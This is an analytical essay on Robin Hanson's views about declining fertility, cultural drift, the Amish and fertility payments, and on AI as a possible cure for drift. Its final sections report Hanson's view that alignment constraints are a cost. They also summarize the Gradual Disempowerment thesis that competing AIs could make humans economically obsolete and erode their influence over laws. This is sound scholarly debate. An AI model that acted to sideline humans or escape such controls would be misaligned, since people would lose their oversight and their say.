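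This gives Hanson a second reason to oppose an AI pause, but a weak one if the pause is short. Six months is less than one percent of even his lowest estimate of the time available, 58 years. A pause of several decades could use up most of that time.

AI may help sustain innovation without matching humans at everything. One reply in the same comments accepts that full human-level AI would prevent the decline but says that AI far short of that "won't make much difference". This is harder to believe now that AI can prove major theorems while people still do most jobs. Hanson could answer that innovation consists mostly of small improvements made all over the economy, so automating research alone isn't enough. He used the same premise to argue against foom in 2008. If the premise is wrong, a shrinking population threatens innovation less, but foom is also more plausible.

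### Who would end the decline

The blogger Kevin Drum expects fertility to correct itself. In the Jabberwocking post *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, he argues that people who don't want children leave fewer descendants than people who do, so the population slowly reaches a new equilibrium.

Hanson replied to this kind of argument in *How Long Will Population Fall?* in May 2024. He described a 2019 paper in *Evolution and Human Behavior* that assumes a heritability of 0.3, meaning inherited differences account for 30 percent of the variation in how many children people have. It projects a world fertility of 2.21 in 2100, compared with 1.82 if nothing is inherited. But it assumes that fertility would otherwise stop falling near replacement. According to other work he cites, culture could push fertility down faster than selection pushes it up. Hanson was suspicious of the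 idea that selection would rescue the modern world, because it had not rescued ancient Greece or Rome.

Rome is a poor example, because an article Hanson had linked to suggests that the empire's population was nearly stationary and that only the elite limited their families, as a reader of Overcoming Bias noticed. Selection may also be stronger today, because where contraception is easy and almost all children survive, how many children people have depends much more on how many they want. *Perpetually Declining Population?* argues that evolution would raise fertility long before the world was down to ten million births a year. This is a good argument against extinction but a weaker one against Hanson's forecast, in which fertility also recovers, though only after several centuries.

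Hanson expects the recovery to come from groups like the Amish. He told Rutt that they had doubled every 20 years for a century and now numbered more than 300,000, so two more centuries at that rate would make them 300 million. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that 250,000 Amish growing by 3.6 percent a year would reach only 8.6 million in a century. That is consistent with Hanson's figure, because a population growing by 3.6 percent a year doubles about every 20 years, and a second century would bring the reader's total to about 295 million.

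Drum doubts that any group can keep this up for so long. He argues that insular groups stay small and that they start having fewer children if they open up: "Big and insular just isn't a stable combination." Hanson's description of the Amish suggests how they might grow while remaining insular. Their communities typically have about a hundred members and split when they get too big, so the population can grow while each community stays small. He thinks they reject cars and phones mainly to limit contact with outsiders.

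So far most Amish children stay in the community. One reader recalled that more than 90 percent remain Amish and that the share who leave has fallen over the generations. Another, commenting on Overcoming Bias, reported that growth had slowed after 2012, and that there were 378,190 Amish in 2023 instead of the 599,567 the earlier trend would have produced. That comparison looks wrong, because a population that doubled every 20 years and reached 599,567 in 2023 would have had about 410,000 people in 2012, more than the actual number of Amish in 2023.

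A better reason for doubt is that the Amish depend on the society around them. Hanson noted that they want doctors in their communities but struggle to keep them, because medical training exposes students to the outside world. They also rely on outsiders for defence. A mostly Amish country would have to train its own doctors and soldiers, and nobody knows whether it could do so and stay Amish. Hanson says he doesn't know which groups will succeed, and calls the Amish and similar groups only the best bets.

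Hanson also compares the Amish to the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire mainly by doubling every 40 years for 300 years. Readers replied that Christianity grew by converting people, and one who checked the book Hanson recommended found little evidence about Christian birth rates. If Christianity grew mainly through conversion, the comparison fails, because the Amish rarely seek converts.

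Even if such groups inherit the world, they may not all resist innovation. A Haredi (strictly Orthodox Jewish) reader described their community as fairly supportive of it. Another reader thought that if only the Amish were left, some would break away to profit from being the world's only big innovators. The length of the pause would therefore depend partly on which groups grew fastest.

### Paying parents

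In *Will Nations Fund Fertility?* (10 September 2023), Hanson argued that governments were unlikely to pay people to have children. Twelve days later he marked the post as wrong, having realized that every new citizen takes on a share of the national debt, which gives the state a financial reason to want more citizens. Published estimates of what the United States has promised to pay out range from $100 trillion to $245 trillion, or $300,000 to $730,000 per person. Hanson argued that the government could borrow up to that amount per person to bring about one extra birth and recover it from the child's future taxes. It would hold back part of the money until the child grew up, and account for births that would have happened anyway.

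In May 2024 he proposed a different version in *Robust Efficient Fertility*. Parents would receive a fixed percentage of the taxes their child later pays, and could sell this right for cash immediately. Buyers would pay more for the right if the child was likely to earn more, so the payment would roughly match what each child would later contribute. Hanson presents this as a remedy for a market failure. He argues that almost everyone would willingly pay to exist, but the law doesn't let parents charge their children for it, so people have too few children.

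Hanson still forecasts decline, because governments have been able to make such large payments for decades and none has considered it. He also fears that elites would reject the cultural changes that higher fertility requires, such as earlier marriage, shorter schooling and less intensive parenting.

In *Revisiting Hansonian Fertility Policy*, Halberstadt (2026) criticizes a variant of the plan by the writer Cremieux Recueil, published in November on the forum LessWrong. The parents' share of taxes would gradually replace Social Security, the American state pension. Halberstadt thinks voters would refuse, since the median American voter is 52. He also expects a taboo against profiting from one's children, and considers money that arrives decades later a weak reason to have a child now. Hanson would let parents sell their right to the taxes, which solves the last problem, but parents who sold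 it would still need a pension. Halberstadt would keep Social Security and have the government auction a share of each child's future taxes to companies and give the parents the proceeds as a baby bonus.

The taboo may be weaker than he thinks. A commenter called Viliam described a Slovak law that lets taxpayers direct 2 percent of their tax to each living parent, and reported no social pressure against it. But Viliam doubted that the law persuades anyone to have children, because the sum is small and a later government could easily repeal it.

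Halberstadt doubts that his own version would return fertility to replacement, though it might come close. He also expects a net cost to the government, since a larger population needs more public spending. This is a serious problem for Hanson's claim that nations could pay parents at no net cost. Dividing the debt by the population shows what a new citizen might contribute to existing obligations, but leaves out what the government will spend on that citizen.

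Halberstadt suggests trying the policy in 20 randomly chosen American counties, alongside ten alternatives, and comparing the results after two years. The government would have to guarantee the payments for at least 20 years. Otherwise parents might rush to have children before the money ran out, and the trial would count births that would have happened later anyway.

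## Cultural drift, and AI as a possible cure

Hanson regards low fertility as a symptom of a wider problem with culture. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with the writer Ivan Vendrov, he said that culture would go wrong in many other ways even if governments solved low fertility. He came to this view by asking why birth rates were falling. He found roughly half a dozen cultural trends behind the fall and was puzzled that they all pushed in the same direction.

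Hanson argued in his 2024 Quillette essay "Beware Cultural Drift" that the process that used to keep cultures adaptive had broken down. He has since developed the argument on his blog.

### How Hanson thinks cultural evolution broke

Hanson starts from the theory, popularized by Joseph Henrich in *The Secret of Our Success*, that humans outdid other animals mainly because they copy one another reliably, so useful habits accumulate over generations. Hanson calls this literal natural selection, because habits pass from person to person, vary, and differ in how well they spread. A child has two biological parents but can copy many other people, including peers, so culture changes much faster than DNA.

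Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cultures in the adaptive region of this space grow and split, while those outside it shrink and disappear. Whether cultures stay in the region depends on how many there are, how much better they do inside it than outside, how fast it moves as the environment changes, and how much the cultures drift on their own. He thinks all four factors have worsened since about 1700.

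| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, with about a thousand people each | A few hundred national cultures, increasingly merged into one elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and pandemics destroyed cultures that went wrong | Rich, healthy and peaceful cultures rarely die |
| Change in the environment | The world doubled in size about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in under 20 years |
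| Change within cultures | People tried to keep to the old ways | Activists and youth movements win prestige by changing norms |

Governments caused much of the loss of cultural variety. In the late nineteenth century, France turned its peasant communities into one nation with a shared language, often against their wishes, and other states did the same. Vendrov objected that some variety remains, since religious and conservative people still have more children than others. Hanson replied that two cultures, or even ten, are far fewer than hundreds of thousands. He discounts differences in food, clothing and entertainment because people who differ in these ways, such as fans of Star Trek and fans of Star Wars, live in much the same way.

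In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson calls a cultural change drift unless selection favours it or people are following a response that selection built into them long ago, such as acting differently in a crowd. Drift in this sense can be predictable. *Our Big Oops* includes a kind in which people return to the habits of their forager ancestors once the pressures that turned foragers into farmers relax. He thinks this is bringing more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work, religion and fertility. Many people would welcome much of that list, and Hanson claims only that a culture with these habits may not last.

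### Why technology and business still improve

Technology and business have improved faster than ever over the same period. In *i fear maladaptive culture*, a post from May 2024, Hanson uses fishing to explain the difference. Someone who wants more fish can see who catches the most and copy their methods. One person can try a new method, and others will adopt it if it works.

Norms about marriage or schooling are much harder to test. A trial may need a large group and several decades, it is hard to tell which norm caused which result, and people punish those who deviate. People therefore tend to copy almost everything about whoever seems successful. They judge success by their culture's own status markers, so they copy the wrong things if those markers drift.

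Hanson argues that better norms of this kind can spread only if some whole cultures thrive while others die out. He compares these norms to the features that all members of a species must share to mate, which can improve only through competition between species. In a world with a few big cultures, inventions spread well within each culture, but norms of this kind are unlikely to improve. If he is right, rapid technical progress does not show that norms are healthy.

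Cultural change would be less worrying if people changed their norms for good reasons, but Hanson doubts that they do. He reads the research on cultural evolution as showing that copying came before reasoning, and that people often use reason to justify choices they have already made. He expects reason to have the least control where results are hardest to judge, as with norms.

He also offers evidence that competition between groups matters more than change within them. More of today's life comes from fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs, rainforests and rivers, than from large uniform ones. When Vendrov asked how big this effect was, Hanson called it substantial but said he would have to go back to the papers. Industries with many small firms also innovate more than industries with a few big ones. Neither fact is conclusive, because reefs and rainforests differ from other habitats in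 more than fragmentation, and an industry may have many small firms because it is young and has more left to invent.

Corporate cultures are stronger evidence for Hanson's argument. Managers can fire almost anyone and stand to make a fortune by keeping a firm's culture healthy, yet Hanson says these cultures usually decay. Industries improve mainly because good firms replace bad ones. Rutt, who had turned two companies around, said that at one, only 10 of the original 110 people remained after a year. If managers with such powers usually fail, national leaders, who have weaker powers and incentives, should do worse. Some of this decay may be a statistical effect, though, because firms that survive their first ten years have partly been lucky and are likely to be less lucky afterward.

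### A worked illustration

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how these conditions combine. Let *x* be the distance between a norm and its most adaptive value. In each generation selection removes a fraction *s* of that distance, and a random change is added:

*x*′ = (1 − *s*)*x* + noise

If the noise has a typical size of *σ*, the typical distance eventually settles at *σ* / √(1 − (1 − *s*)²). With *s* = 0.2 and *σ* = 1, the distance is about 1.7. With *s* = 0.02 and *σ* = 2, it is about 10. Weaker selection alone would raise it to about 5, and the larger noise doubles that. Weaker selection also makes mistakes last longer. Selection halves an existing error in about three generations when *s* = 0.2, and in about 34 when *s* = 0.02.

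A changing environment adds to the problem. If the best value moves by *d* each generation, the norm trails it by *d*/*s* on average. If *d* is 0.1, the norm trails by 0.5 when *s* is 0.2, and by 5 when *s* is 0.02.

To see why variety matters, suppose a culture thrives if its norm is within 1 of the best value, and the noise follows a bell curve. If the typical distance from the best value is 10, only about 8 percent of cultures thrive. Among 100,000 independent cultures, that leaves about 8,000 to replace the rest, while a single world culture has only an 8 percent chance of thriving.

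The model also shows a limit to Hanson's argument. As long as *s* is above zero, the typical distance eventually stops growing, so norms drift indefinitely only if there is no selection. Hanson accepts that differences in fertility still select among cultures, though slowly. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how far norms will drift before this selection stops them.

### Fertility and the other evidence

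Fertility is Hanson's main example of cultural drift. Long schooling, late marriage and intensive parenting keep it low, and individuals have little incentive to break with these shared norms.

A reader of *i fear maladaptive culture* thought economics explained falling fertility better than cultural drift did, because women's work has become as valuable as men's, children contribute less to family income, and fewer of them die young. The reader added that Japan did not have fewer children just to copy the West. A common economic cause would also explain why so many trends point the same way, which would be odd if norms were drifting at random. Kearney and Levine give norms a larger role by emphasizing changing priorities, but economic change may have helped shift those priorities.

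Hanson's theory allows for this, since it includes an environment that changes faster than norms can adapt. But then the problem would be that norms adapted too slowly to modern work, and cultural activists would be much less to blame.

Beyond fertility, Hanson points to rising mental illness and drug addiction, over-complex law, over-regulation of business, and too much spending on education and medicine. He calls drift in these areas believable but is most confident about fertility. That ranking seems right, because each of these trends has other possible causes, and it is unclear that heavy spending on medicine, for example, makes a culture less likely to survive. He also argues more generally that a few large changes in norms might be harmless, but a thousand unchecked ones are probably bad overall. This argument gives a reason to worry, but it doesn't identify which changes did the damage.

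### What counts as adaptive, and who should care

Readers have complained that Hanson shifts between meanings of *adaptive*. A norm can spread because outsiders imitate it or because the people who hold it have many children. An AI can spread because it makes a profit for its owner, who then runs more copies. One reader of *AI is Acceleration* pointed out that modern culture displaced the peasant cultures that came before it. If adaptive means good at spreading, modern culture has been adaptive and those peasant cultures were not.

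Hanson's definition of natural selection covers anything that inherits, varies and differs in its ability to make copies. That allows for cultural evolution without DNA, but it doesn't settle whether to count people or ideas. His better answer is that a culture with few children can grow for a while by recruiting other people's. Vendrov suggested that this might continue indefinitely, since European cities lasted for centuries as population sinks. Hanson replied that people leave strict religious groups partly because a large, attractive civilization is there to join. Once it has shrunk, those who leave won't necessarily rebuild it. Modern culture could therefore have been adaptive for two centuries and still be maladaptive over the next few. Its past success doesn't refute Hanson's forecast, though the forecast could still be wrong.

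*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk he gave in 2024, asks why anyone outside modern culture should mind if the Amish replace it, since selection would seem to be working as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their culture that would be lost, and that Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to prevent its fall. He most values open intellectual inquiry, which he doesn't expect the Amish or Haredim to preserve. His alarm therefore depends on values from inside the culture, as the post suggested.

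Hanson expects the successors to become rich and peaceful in turn, merge into another monoculture and start drifting themselves. In the October 2026 post "Directed Culture Trials", he warned that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways other than mass death and fragmentation to drive adaptation. Even someone who would be happy with an Amish world might regret such a cycle.

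Vendrov thinks modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that it will collapse. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift* he recalls that the forecast of collapse first struck him as "positively relaxing" next to a one-in-six chance of human extinction this century. He wondered whether something like monasteries could keep truth-seeking alive. Hanson answered that later cultures might hunt down whatever offended them, as he says Christians did with much of Roman culture, and that industrial know-how disappears when nobody uses it. Vendrov also cites the cultural evolution scholar Robert Boyd, who thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics.

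Vendrov also found something circular in the argument, because people's wish to protect parts of their culture from natural selection helped to cause the drift. To get around this, Hanson suggests choosing the few things one cares about most and attaching them to something adaptive. He doesn't expect to save the whole culture.

Hanson's favourite remedy is futarchy, a form of government that uses prediction markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal, such as having a million people live in space soon. He also suggests for-profit government, which would have a financial reason to abandon rules that don't work. Vendrov noticed that modern values seem to block every remedy. Hanson thinks hostility to new ways of life was harmless when the world had plenty of variety, and became an obstacle only once that variety was gone.

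### What AI would change

AI might provide a way around these values. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson wrote that he had become a bit more optimistic, provided that human-level AI or ems arrive before the present civilization falls. Most people don't want capitalism to control more of human life, but they seem more willing to let it run the world of AIs. He thinks capitalism could drive cultural evolution there strongly enough to end drift.

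Hanson told Vendrov that for-profit orphanages would raise a lot of children if the law let them sell the children at 18, and admitted that most people hate such ideas. By contrast, companies already build and copy AIs for profit without much public objection.

AIs would not be immune to drift. Hanson expects people to make them in their own image, so that AIs also take their norms from a culture. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he considers how that culture would evolve:

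- **Selection** would be much stronger. With AI wages at subsistence, poverty and war could again destroy cultures that went wrong.
- **Variety** could go either way. Cheaper travel and communication would push digital minds toward a single culture, but different groups might manage the move from humans to AIs differently.
- **Internal change** would probably stay about as fast as it is among humans, relative to the faster pace of everything else.
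- **The environment** would change far faster, because the economy would grow far faster.

In the interview he concluded that AI would plausibly improve only one of the conditions and that this "may not be enough". In the earlier model, if AI raised *s* from 0.02 back to 0.2 and the noise stayed at 2, the typical distance would fall from 10 to about 3.3. But if the noise tripled to 6, the distance would return to 10, cancelling the improvement. Even strong selection works only if cultures differ, and they might not differ enough in a world full of copies of a few AI models.

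Hanson fears that people will prevent the cure by loving or hating AIs too much. They may love AIs and protect them from capitalism in the ways they protect humans, or hate AIs and pass laws that tie them to human culture in the name of alignment. AI culture would then decline along with human culture. He calls this "yet another neglected cost of AI safety efforts", and prefers that people see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic".

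How much alignment would limit the evolution of better norms depends on what it requires. Making AIs share every current human norm would stop them from evolving better ones, but requiring them only not to kill or steal would leave them free to differ in most other ways. That rule is also a norm, though, and competition would weaken it wherever AIs gained by breaking it. Someone outside the competition would have to enforce it, and that kind of control over AIs makes Hanson uneasy.

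He also expects much of this to happen without AI. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that capitalism made work more efficient and more regimented, and that people used their new wealth to keep love, friendship, parenting and government free of the same discipline. Those are the areas that have drifted, and he expects large capitalist organizations to eventually constrain them too. He thinks competition among AIs earning subsistence wages could make this happen sooner.

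### Saving civilization or saving humans

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, see danger in the kind of competition that Hanson hopes for. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. Once AIs do these things better, that need disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Firms that replace humans gain wealth, which they can use to shape laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Anyone who resists replacing humans loses out to competitors. All this could happen without any AI plotting against people or suddenly becoming much more capable.

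*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, makes the point in terms close to Hanson's. Cultural evolution has had to stay within the range of cultures that keep humans economically productive, and therefore alive, but this constraint disappears when AIs make human labour obsolete.

In 1700, a peasant culture that starved its members died with them, so selection favoured cultures whose members survived and had children to carry them on. Under the selection Hanson wants, a culture of AIs could flourish without any humans. Selection would still make it adaptive, but for AIs and their owners. One reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want this, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

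Hanson can reply that his cure does not require humans to die, and that they could live off their property if AIs respect the law. But in *AI is Acceleration* he expects competition to push human wages down to what an AI needs to subsist, well below what a person needs. His position therefore relies on laws that protect people whose work nobody needs, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competition to erode those people's influence over the laws.

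The cure would not necessarily raise human birth rates either. If digital minds took the place of the missing workers and inventors, the human population could keep falling while the economy boomed.

Hanson told Vendrov that his priority is to avoid extinction and for something that comes from humanity to continue. Since he counts AIs as descendants, the cure could succeed by that standard even if humans dwindled. Someone who cares about humans in particular has less reason to want it. Hanson expects human numbers to recover after a few centuries if drift continues, but that recovery is not assured under his cure.
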